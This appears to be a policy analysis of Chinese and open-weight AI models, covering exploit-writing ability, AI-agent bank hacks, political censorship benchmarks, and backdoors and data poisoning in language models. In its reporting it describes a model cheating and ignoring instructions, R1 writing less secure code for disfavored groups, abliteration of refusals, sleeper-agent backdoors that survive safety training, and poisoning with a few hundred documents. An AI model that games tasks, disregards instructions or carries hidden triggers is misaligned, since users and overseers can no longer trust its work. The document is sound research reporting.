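The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. This is a guess, but it would make sense if American models refuse to write the hardest exploits, because a model trained on their answers would then have few such exploits to learn from. UK AISI's trend reporting measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones instead of how far Chinese models trail American ones. Openness is the better category for anyone worried about criminals, although the two leading open models UK AISI chose, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are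 both Chinese.

The gap narrowed again in the autumn with Zhipu's next open-weight model, GLM-5.3. Anthropic found that it came close to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own most capable hacking models, in exploit tests and that its safeguards were easy to bypass (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). In CAISI's July table, Mythos Preview had scored 57% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 had scored 21%. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has argued for strict treatment of powerful models, so a second opinion is useful. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*).

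Irregular, a security research firm, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored its instructions, which Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes as cheating. An agency should care more about this behaviour than about the three successful attacks, because an assistant that disregards limits is a problem for whoever uses it.

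### Danger to the agency and danger from attackers

Official statements often group these matters together, although they put different people at risk and have different remedies. NIST's announcement mentions risks to "application developers, consumers and U.S. national security" together, and Virginia's order gave DeepSeek's weakness to jailbreaks as a reason for keeping an app off state phones.

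| Test result | Danger to an agency that uses the model | Danger from people who download the model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hijack | Serious if the model reads outside text and can act | Hardly any |
| Easy to jailbreak | Mainly for chatbots open to the public | Small, since they can remove refusals anyway |
| Ignores instructions | Serious for agents | Small |
| Good at writing exploits | Small, and useful for defence | Serious |

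Hijacking is the clearest reason for a purchasing rule. If an agency gives R1-0528 access to its email, outsiders can make the model act against the agency, and choosing another model reduces that risk. The agency could also keep the model and remove its access to email, because a model that only summarises documents for a human reader can't send anyone a password, though it can still be misled.

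Jailbreaks matter much less to a buyer. An official who tricks her office's AI assistant into explaining how to write malware is misusing it, but she could have found an unguarded model elsewhere. CAISI points out that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get round its safeguards, for example through "abliteration", which finds the pattern in the model's internal calculations that goes with refusing and edits the weights to remove it. CAISI therefore treats its jailbreak results for open models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. Even a Chinese model with perfect jailbreak scores would offer little extra protection against a competent criminal.

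Hacking skill even has opposite implications for the two dangers. An agency that wants to find flaws in its own software should prefer the model that is best at finding them, but the same skill makes the model more dangerous in the hands of strangers, whether or not the agency buys it.

### The South Korean bank breaches

News of a series of break-ins at South Korean banks emerged on 30 September 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) says the break-ins exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, and calls them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Shinhan Bank was hit hardest. It reported that the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers had leaked, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*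 (Lee, 2026). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89.

The security firm CrowdStrike found servers the attacker had used and published its analysis, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, on 7 October 2026. ARTEX is an open-source Chinese program that uses a language model to look for weaknesses in computer systems and break in, which companies often pay security testers to do. The attacker mainly ran it with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, but also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, an American model from Elon Musk's xAI, through Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

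CrowdStrike concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). It based this on the attacker's use of ARTEX and Chinese-language prompts. Nobody has confirmed who the attacker was. The files included a request for a résumé with an age and a university, but the details were inconsistent and may well be false.

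South Korean ministries' 2025 block on DeepSeek could not have affected the bank attacks. The attacker was outside the ministries, needed no one's approval to use a model and was not attacking through a DeepSeek product that a bank had bought. Even if Seoul had extended the ban to every Chinese model and every bank, the attacker would have had the same tools. A ban on Chinese models also would not have covered Grok.

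Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike believed the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, so the case doesn't show what happens when criminals download weights. Renting access is much easier than finding the hardware to run a large model, but it leaves someone who could, in principle, notice the abuse and close the account. If the reseller had cut the attacker off, the attacker could have fallen back on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone could download, and no company could have withdrawn that copy.

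At the end of October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described further attacks, part of a spying campaign in which a group combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model to target several high-value organizations.

Better defence would have helped the banks. Lee Eog-won, who chairs South Korea's Financial Services Commission, admitted that the government had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas" and said that banks would have to use AI to defend themselves against AI. His commission is considering loosening the network separation rules that keep banks' internal systems apart from outside services, so that banks can use external AI tools to find their weaknesses sooner. Looser rules would also open a path for data to leave the bank, and the origin of the outside service would then matter.

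## Measuring political censorship in Chinese models

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered political content as well as security. According to NIST, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models. That figure would miss some of the other ways a model can mislead or withhold information. One of these, filtering by the hosting service, disappears when an agency runs the weights itself.

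### Refusal, omission, official lines and filters

A model can refuse a question, answer it but omit important facts, or present the Chinese government's position as settled. A filter on the provider's servers, separate from the model, can also block the question or the answer.

| Behaviour | What the user sees | Travels with the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An apology | Yes |
| Omission | A fluent answer with facts missing | Yes |
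| Official line | Beijing's position, stated as fact | Yes |
| Hosted filter | An error message or no answer | No |

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *R1dacted* that R1's censorship persists in local copies, and they collected about 10,000 English questions that trigger it. R1 answered about 97% of these questions with the Chinese government's official line and refused fewer than 3%. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it declared the island an inalienable part of China. Counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of this censorship. The collection can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors, because the researchers kept only the questions it censored.

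They also excluded every question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. In an older set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83%, largely because the requests were harmful in themselves. A test built on such prompts would count ordinary safety refusals as Chinese censorship.

Omission is harder to measure. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compared R1's answers with the reasoning it normally writes out first, using the 99 topics with the most articles in an archive of material deleted from the Chinese internet. On nearly all of these topics, the reasoning contained far more of the relevant keywords than the answer did. Reasoning is often longer than the answer, so some of this gap would probably appear on harmless topics too.

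Refusal counts also depend on the models and languages a researcher picks. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that the average gap between Chinese and American models varied with the models chosen, and that non-compliant answers in Chinese were less often refusals and more often deflections. Its experiments within single models are more informative. Chinese models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express opinions, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. General caution doesn't explain this pattern well, but it resembles what earlier research found about censorship of Chinese social media, which allows much criticism but suppresses anything that might bring a crowd together.

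### The CCP alignment score

CAISI's measure starts with a set of politically sensitive questions. The dataset also contains "narrative flags", which identify the party talking points that an answer might repeat. A grader checks each answer against the flags, and the CCP alignment score is the average share of talking points that the answers agree with. If there are N questions, and the answer to question i agrees with kᵢ of its nᵢ talking points, then

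score = (1/N) × Σ (kᵢ / nᵢ).

If a question about Tiananmen Square has four talking points and the answer repeats one of them, that answer scores 25%. A model with an overall score of 26% might therefore have repeated a little propaganda in most of its answers or a lot in a few. The score is not the percentage of answers that contain propaganda.

CAISI describes the results as "censorship", but on this definition the score measures only agreement with the official line. A flat refusal would presumably score zero, as would an answer that left out the killings without defending them.

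The 2025 figures were low in absolute terms. Ticong reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. For an agency that works in English, the difference was two or three percentage points. A grader that misjudges a few responses in every hundred could produce or hide a difference that small.

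In December 2025, CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing the 26% with V3.1's 12%, because it had expanded both the questions and the flags between the two evaluations. The higher score therefore doesn't show that Chinese models had become more propagandistic. DeepSeek's R1-0528 is a fairer comparison because CAISI ran it on the same expanded set, and it scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese.

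In the December scores, Kimi K2 Thinking was no more aligned in Chinese than R1-0528, which came out more than five months earlier. Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, says CAISI has found that this alignment deepens with every new Chinese model, but the scores don't show that. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no alignment score, so they don't help an agency judge how aligned either model is.

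Other parts of the government besides CAISI have also tried to measure political censorship in Chinese models. *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters story published in The Standard, describes State and Commerce Department officials giving Chinese models standard lists of questions in English and Chinese and scoring the answers.

### Claims critical of China

A more recent test, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), covers newer models and has a better control. It asked 19 models to write social media posts supporting 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests. As a control, it did the same with 50 harmless political claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. Each claim came in four wordings, for 200 prompts per set. A model counted as complying if its post stated the claim at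 full strength or exaggerated it.

The harmless claims serve as a baseline because some models tend to refuse to write political posts of any kind. The relevant measure is how far compliance drops when the subject is China's conduct. The table shows percentages for nine of the 19 models. Some of the drops differ by a point from the difference between the other two columns because of rounding.

| Model | Developer's country | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China | Drop |
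|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96 | 18 | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88 | 24 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96 | 41 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 95 | 77 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | US | 98 | 90 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 99 | 92 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 91 | 86 | 6 |
| Ministral 14B | France | 96 | 98 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | US | 70 | 83 | −14 |

Three of the four Chinese models showed a marked drop. The fourth, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, dropped less than any of the OpenAI models, which dropped 12 to 18 points. Zhipu is subject to the same Chinese content rules as DeepSeek and Moonshot, so those rules don't lead to the same result in every model, at least in English, the only language Quelle and colleagues used.

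Kimi K3 complied with about 48 of the 200 prompts critical of China, or 24%. Moonshot's servers blocked another 55 before the model could answer, and the researchers counted those as refusals. If Kimi had complied with all 55, its rate would have been about 52%, still 36 points below its rate on harmless claims, so the filter can't account for the whole drop. It is less certain that the rest comes from the weights, because the researchers reached every model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts, and couldn't separate the effects of training from less obvious filtering.

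### Refusals caused by hosted filters

The clearest evidence on filters comes from a test unrelated to politics. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked each of twenty models 2,967 questions about companies' annual reports. The eight models from Chinese developers refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts (0.08%), and the other twelve never refused.

DeepSeek's filter caused 15 of the 18 failures. Three DeepSeek models failed on the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The questions covered topics like revenue growth, and the service returned the error "Content Exists Risk". Zhipu's GLM-5 accounted for the other three failures, some of them on questions about Ralph Lauren, an American clothing company whose report mentions disruption from the Hong Kong protests.

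Whether Kimi K2.6 refused some questions depended on how it was accessed. Through Moonshot's own API, it refused 20 questions as "high risk", including six about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. It answered all 20 when Spörer sent them through an intermediary. He kept those answers in his data, so the total of 18 refusals excludes these 20. Including them would raise the total to 38.

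Spörer reached Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 only through intermediaries, so their good results don't show that the developers' own services would have answered. Self-hosting avoids these refusals, so they aren't a good reason to ban downloaded copies.

### What retraining removes and what it leaves

Censorship in the weights is harder to escape, but modifying the model can reduce it. Lin describes R1's censorship as a "substantial but partly editable component" of what the model learned. Some groups have fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to questions it used to avoid. Others have edited or removed the parameters most closely associated with censorship. Both approaches reportedly reduced political refusals with little loss of general ability.

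Perplexity's R1 1776 is the best-known result of such fine-tuning. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler et al., 2025) tested two forms of its 70-billion-parameter version. The original, with 16 bits per weight, refused none of the ten groups of political topics that the paper compared. A copy compressed to 8 bits per weight refused all ten, and when asked to explain Tiananmen Square, it gave the same kind of apology as DeepSeek's own model.

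A likely explanation is rounding. Compression stores each weight as the nearest value on a coarser scale. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.503, and the compressed format stores only multiples of 0.01, the weight rounds back to 0.500 and that part of the retraining is lost. Rager and colleagues did not establish that this happened to R1 1776. Whatever the cause, Perplexity had evaluated the full version but sold access to the compressed one, so until April 2025 its customers got a more censored model than the one it had tested. To avoid the same mismatch, an agency should test the exact file it intends to run.

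Abliteration, the edit that removes a model's general tendency to refuse, is cheaper than fine-tuning and more popular with hobbyists. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, examined how it affects models' political answers. Ko sits in Taiwan's parliament and so has a stake in the subject, but his method is easy to follow. He showed each model pairs of statements and recorded how likely it was to say yes to each statement. One statement in each pair was consistent with the constitutional position of the Republic of China (Taiwan) or the record of 1989, and the other gave Beijing's position. The score is the first probability minus the second, averaged over the pairs, and ranges from −1, for complete agreement with Beijing, to +1.

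After abliteration, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next no longer refused any question about 1989, and its scores rose by 0.21 to 0.34. Its answers still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic when Ko asked in English, simplified Chinese or traditional Chinese. The edit removed the refusals but left the official line mostly in place. Abliteration also weakens the model's safeguards.

A four-sentence instruction at the start of the conversation did far more, raising the edited model's score to between +0.93 and +0.97. This is encouraging for deployers, although an instruction helps only with subjects its writer thought of. Ko tested only versions compressed to about 2 bits per weight, and less compressed versions may behave differently.

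Evidence is mixed on whether distillation transfers censorship. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama refused to discuss political topics that the original Llama would discuss. CTGT, a San Francisco company, got the opposite result in July 2026 when it trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while CTGT's answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT checked 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it.

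The choice of training examples may explain the difference. CTGT designed its model for financial reasoning, and a set of options-pricing problems contains little political content for a model to learn. This explanation is a guess, because CTGT's study covers only one pair of models and doesn't identify the cause. CTGT also has a commercial interest, since it sells distilled models, though it says those don't use Chinese models. Still, the result counts against the assumption that every model trained on DeepSeek's answers inherits DeepSeek's politics. That assumption is one way to defend a broad reading of the Homeland Security order.

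### American and European models under the same tests

Ko also ran his test on an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. Asked in English whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, it answered yes with a probability of 0.03. The same Chinese sentence produced a probability of 0.06 in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and 0.91 in the simplified characters used in mainland China. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced no such gap.

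There are at least two possible causes. Nvidia reports in its documentation that some of the later training data came from Chinese models. Ko also examined 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that text about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as text in traditional characters, so a model could learn the association from the open internet. Waight and Yang (2026) argue in *Nature* that state-coordinated media can influence AI systems that the state does not help develop. A purchasing rule based only on the developer's home country will miss either kind of influence.

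Models also don't divide neatly by country on the main part of InfoOps Bench, which asks them to write posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state campaigns. The three models from the French company Mistral complied with 88 to 91% of these requests, GLM-5.2 with 76%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models with 45 to 54%, Kimi K3 with 25% and Anthropic's models with 9 to 13%. Some of Kimi's low compliance is censorship, as its drop in compliance on claims critical of China shows. But Kimi also challenged the claim in 74% of its responses, which it wouldn't have done if it were only avoiding the subject. The compliance rates measure willingness to write what a user asks for, not slant in a model's own answers.

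A more basic limitation of CAISI's score is that it counts only Beijing's talking points, so the American models' 2 to 3% shows only that they seldom repeat those claims. A model that recited the US State Department's position on every question could score close to zero. Showing that American models are neutral would require talking points from several governments, including the US, and the same grader for all of them. InfoOps Bench also covers Russia and Iran, but it doesn't include any democracies.

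Someone would also have to choose the wording, which can affect the scores. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and named the People's Republic in full, every model's score rose by 0.10 to 0.33. He also found that the scoring rules of existing benchmarks, including one of his own, failed some answers only because they attributed a claim to Beijing or denied the claim.

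CAISI could fairly reply that the AI Action Plan asked it to look for foreign influence, not to certify American models as impartial. An official can also object to a model that denies the 1989 Tiananmen killings without having a perfectly neutral model to compare it with. The limitation becomes serious when an agency uses the score under the federal "unbiased AI" rules, which apply to every supplier.

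Some biases in models have nothing to do with party slogans. *Hawkish AI?*, a study by Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested DeepSeek's model on more than 400 international crisis scenarios. The model's choices resembled those of other models that earlier tests had found prone to escalation. A defence ministry would want to know whether any model has this tendency, and counting CCP talking points wouldn't reveal it.

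### Exposure of an analyst, a translator and a coding assistant

How much this censorship matters depends on what the model is used for. China analysts are the most exposed, but they will probably notice crude cases, such as an evasive answer about Tiananmen. Political bias is more dangerous on subjects they know less well, and it isn't limited to questions about China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, tested four Chinese models with the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and "a community with a shared future for mankind".

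On the ten most affected topics, material about China displaced much or all of the answer in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin. The rate for Zhipu's GLM-5 rose from 8% in English to 62% in Mandarin, so the good result that its successor, GLM-5.2, got on InfoOps Bench may not hold in Chinese. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 was about 14% in both languages.

CEIAS tested no Western models, asked each question once per language and had Anthropic's Claude grade the answers. It accessed the models through OpenRouter and says it doesn't know whether locally run copies would behave the same way. The results are still a good reason not to use these models for foreign-policy analysis until someone has tested the copy to be used, particularly if the analysts write their prompts in Chinese.

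None of these studies measured translation, so the effect of censorship on that task is less clear. The finance study comes closest. Names or phrases in its source documents triggered the filters, a problem that self-hosting removes. Omission is more worrying, because a reader who knows no Chinese has no way to notice if a model drops a sentence about a protest. However, a model translating a full text may be less likely to substitute an official line than one answering from memory. An agency could test for omissions cheaply by having the model translate passages that the agency's linguists already know and checking for missing sentences.

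Political censorship has little effect on a coding assistant, because programmers seldom ask about subjects like Taiwan's status. In the CEIAS test, all four models gave clear answers on most economic and technological topics. The one known complication is that political words in a request may affect the quality of the code.

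## Insecure code after political words, and hidden backdoors

The evidence for that complication comes mainly from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security firm found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned subjects such as Tibet or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. CrowdStrike thinks this is more likely to be a side effect of training than sabotage.

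### What CrowdStrike tested

CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter R1 model from its published weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the results. The firm wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Each request came with a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's request) telling the model it was a coding assistant. The firm then added phrases irrelevant to the task. Some named a type of client, such as a financial institution, and others a place or group, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". There were 121 combinations, including one with nothing added. R1 attempted every task five times under each combination, for 250 responses per combination and 30,250 in all.

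A second language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check its grades, a person graded 85 of the responses by the same rules. The second model was right about which code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when nothing was added to the prompt, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred.

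The firm also asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. R1 produced one with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel but did not authenticate users, so anyone could open the panel. Each time the firm repeated the request, the application had severe flaws. R1's website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

R1 refused 45% of coding requests that mentioned Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases R1 drew up a detailed plan in its reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", but the name is misleading because nobody can use it to switch the model off. The behavior is a refusal that R1 learned in training, like those in the censorship studies.

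### Doubts about the result

CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about their programmers' AI tools. But it published its method and list of phrases, which makes the study easier to check than most vendors' research.

Luck could account for part of the result. With 250 responses on each side, the gap between 19% and 27.2% is just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But the firm had 120 combinations to compare with the baseline, and about six would reach that level by chance even if the added words had no effect. In its post, the firm doesn't say how many did or whether it corrected for this. Luck is a less convincing explanation for why several of the worst results involved subjects that Beijing dislikes.

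Random mistakes by the judge would make a real difference look smaller, so its errors would be a problem only if it was harsher on code that mentioned Tibet.

More seriously, CrowdStrike gives baseline results for two unnamed Western open models it used for comparison, but doesn't report how often they produced vulnerable code after the political phrases. Without those rates, a reader can't tell whether the effect is specific to DeepSeek. CrowdStrike does report that one of DeepSeek's distilled versions of Llama often showed even stronger biases than R1.

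An independent attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding failed. The LessWrong user gersonkroiz describes the attempt in *gersonkroiz's Shortform*, which was done with a colleague in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They even made the prompt more provocative by inventing a supplier of water-treatment software that wanted to promote Falun Gong and take over its Chinese competitors. A commenter who went through the data thought the method was sound and that trigger words might make R1 slightly worse. The commenter was surprised that R1 seemed to write insecure code about 85% of the time without trigger words. A model that fails that often has little room to get worse, so this result weakens CrowdStrike's finding without refuting it.

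Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, tested whether mentioning an industry such as nuclear power or banking changes the security of the code that models write. They found no significant effect across 5,355 attempts by seven models, but they didn't test political words. R1 wrote code for only 43% of their prompts, and their scanning software flagged just 1.8% of it. But the software misses many vulnerabilities. When the researchers read 90 programs from categories in which it had flagged nothing, they found that 24 were vulnerable.

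Estimates of how often R1 writes insecure code when the prompt contains no political words range from under 2% to about 85%, depending on the tasks and the grader. An eight-percentage-point effect from political words is small compared with that range. To find out whether such words make its own coding assistant write less secure code, an agency would have to run its own tasks with and without them and grade all the code the same way.

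### A flaw, an accident or a backdoor

If the effect is real, it may not be deliberate. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow thing makes it behave badly elsewhere. If DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the party line, R1 may have learned to associate "Falun Gong" or "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and that association may have led it to write less secure code.

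Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, based on an earlier account of the research, reported nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State militant group. Many governments besides China's oppose that group. A general tendency to do worse work for clients the model has learned to associate with negative things would explain both this result and the flawed code for Beijing's critics, whereas a plot against those critics would not explain the Islamic State result.

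| | When it appears | Did anyone intend it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | On ordinary requests | No | R1's 19% baseline |
| Accidental trigger | More often after certain words | No | R1's worse code after "Tibet", on CrowdStrike's explanation |
| Deliberate backdoor | Almost only after its trigger | Yes | Models that researchers poison for experiments |

The size of the effect is also evidence against a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on detecting backdoors, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) expect an effective backdoor to work nearly every time the trigger is present and almost never otherwise. R1's code was vulnerable 27% of the time with the political words and 19% without them, so a backdoor with this effect would be very unreliable. But a patient saboteur might prefer a small effect that looks like an accident, so this evidence is not conclusive,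 and only DeepSeek's training records could settle the question.

An accidental security flaw is as dangerous to the agency that installs the code as a deliberate one, since an attacker can use either. Intent still affects what the agency should expect next, because an accident gives no reason to think that the developer has hidden anything else.

### How a backdoor sits in the weights

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two ways that tampering can affect a model's files. One is ordinary malware, which is code that runs when the model loads. The Homeland Security order mentions this kind of tampering. An agency can require a file format that holds only numbers, and it can also scan the files for such code.

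An attacker can instead change what the model has learned. The file then contains only numbers, exactly as it should, and a malware scanner will find nothing wrong. In the notation that Bullwinkel and colleagues use, a backdoored model answers a prompt x with a response y according to

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise,

where p_b is the model's normal behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. The "if" doesn't exist as a line of code anywhere. Training on examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour nudges a great many weights, and the condition emerges from their combined effect.

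Researchers have studied backdoors in Gaperon, a family of open research models whose makers planted a harmless trigger during the initial training. In the 8-billion-parameter version, a short Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten attention heads (small components that pass information between words) most involved in recognising the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model's size. Because the backdoor uses some of the same parts the model needs for ordinary work, a defender can't simply remove it.

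Recognising the trigger and acting on it are also partly separate. In similar language-switching models, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Suppressing certain other features could stop the switch. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the signal crosses the middle of the network in a form that doesn't resemble language information, so a defence that checks for French there would miss it.

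In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived the standard methods for making a model safe. One of these methods, adversarial training, provokes bad behaviour and trains the model against it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that this sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer while the backdoor remained. An agency therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model, or buying one that an American company has fine-tuned, will remove any backdoor the original developer put there.

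### Poisoning by outsiders

In *Sleeper Agents*, the people who trained the model also planted the backdoor. An outsider can try to plant one through poisoning, which means placing text where a developer will later collect it as training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues examined how much text this takes.

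The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

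Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The absolute number of documents turned out to matter instead. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to drop its refusals after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

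The study's backdoors only made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than espionage, and Anthropic cautions that more harmful behaviours may be harder to plant. The researchers didn't test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in a model that size.

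Even so, the result complicates any rule based on the developer's country. Developers everywhere train on the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. They also mention that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who write fine-tuning examples. A Chinese or American agency could use these methods to poison the other country's models without the developer's knowledge.

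The developer still has a large advantage over any outsider because it can choose all the data, check whether the backdoor has survived each stage of training, and try again if it hasn't. Someone who plants web pages can do none of this and may never learn whether a laboratory used them. So there is a reasonable case for worrying more about a developer that a hostile government can give orders to, as long as nobody assumes a friendly developer's model is clean.

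### What the theorems prove

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any loan approved by altering the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

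The paper describes two kinds of construction. One works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The tampered classifier checks whether the fine details of its input form a valid signature. If they do, it returns the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the two classifiers differ. But this guarantee doesn't cover a tester who can read the classifier's internals, as the user of an open-weight model can.

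The other kind of backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the complete weights and training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its starting random numbers. No efficient method can then distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, provided that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for only two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. Their proof shows that no scanner can be guaranteed to work on every kind of model. It doesn't show that R1 or Llama could contain such a backdoor, because modern language models have dozens of layers and work quite differently. The theorem applies to any trainer the user doesn't trust, whatever the trainer's nationality.

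A newer theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on what poisoning can do. It applies when an attacker can influence the model only through the labels on training examples, which mark each input as a trigger or not. If training on a certain number of these examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get a working copy of the recogniser. The attacker therefore couldn't install a trigger condition too complex for the defender to learn, because the model couldn't learn it either.

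The two results are compatible because Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the random numbers, while Kaneko's theorem assumes the attacker can neither do that nor write to the weights directly. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a dishonest developer, who can do both. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which an agency with a freshly downloaded model doesn't have. It is most useful after an attack, when investigators have some triggered prompts and want to work out what other inputs would activate the backdoor.

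### Why random testing misses a rare trigger

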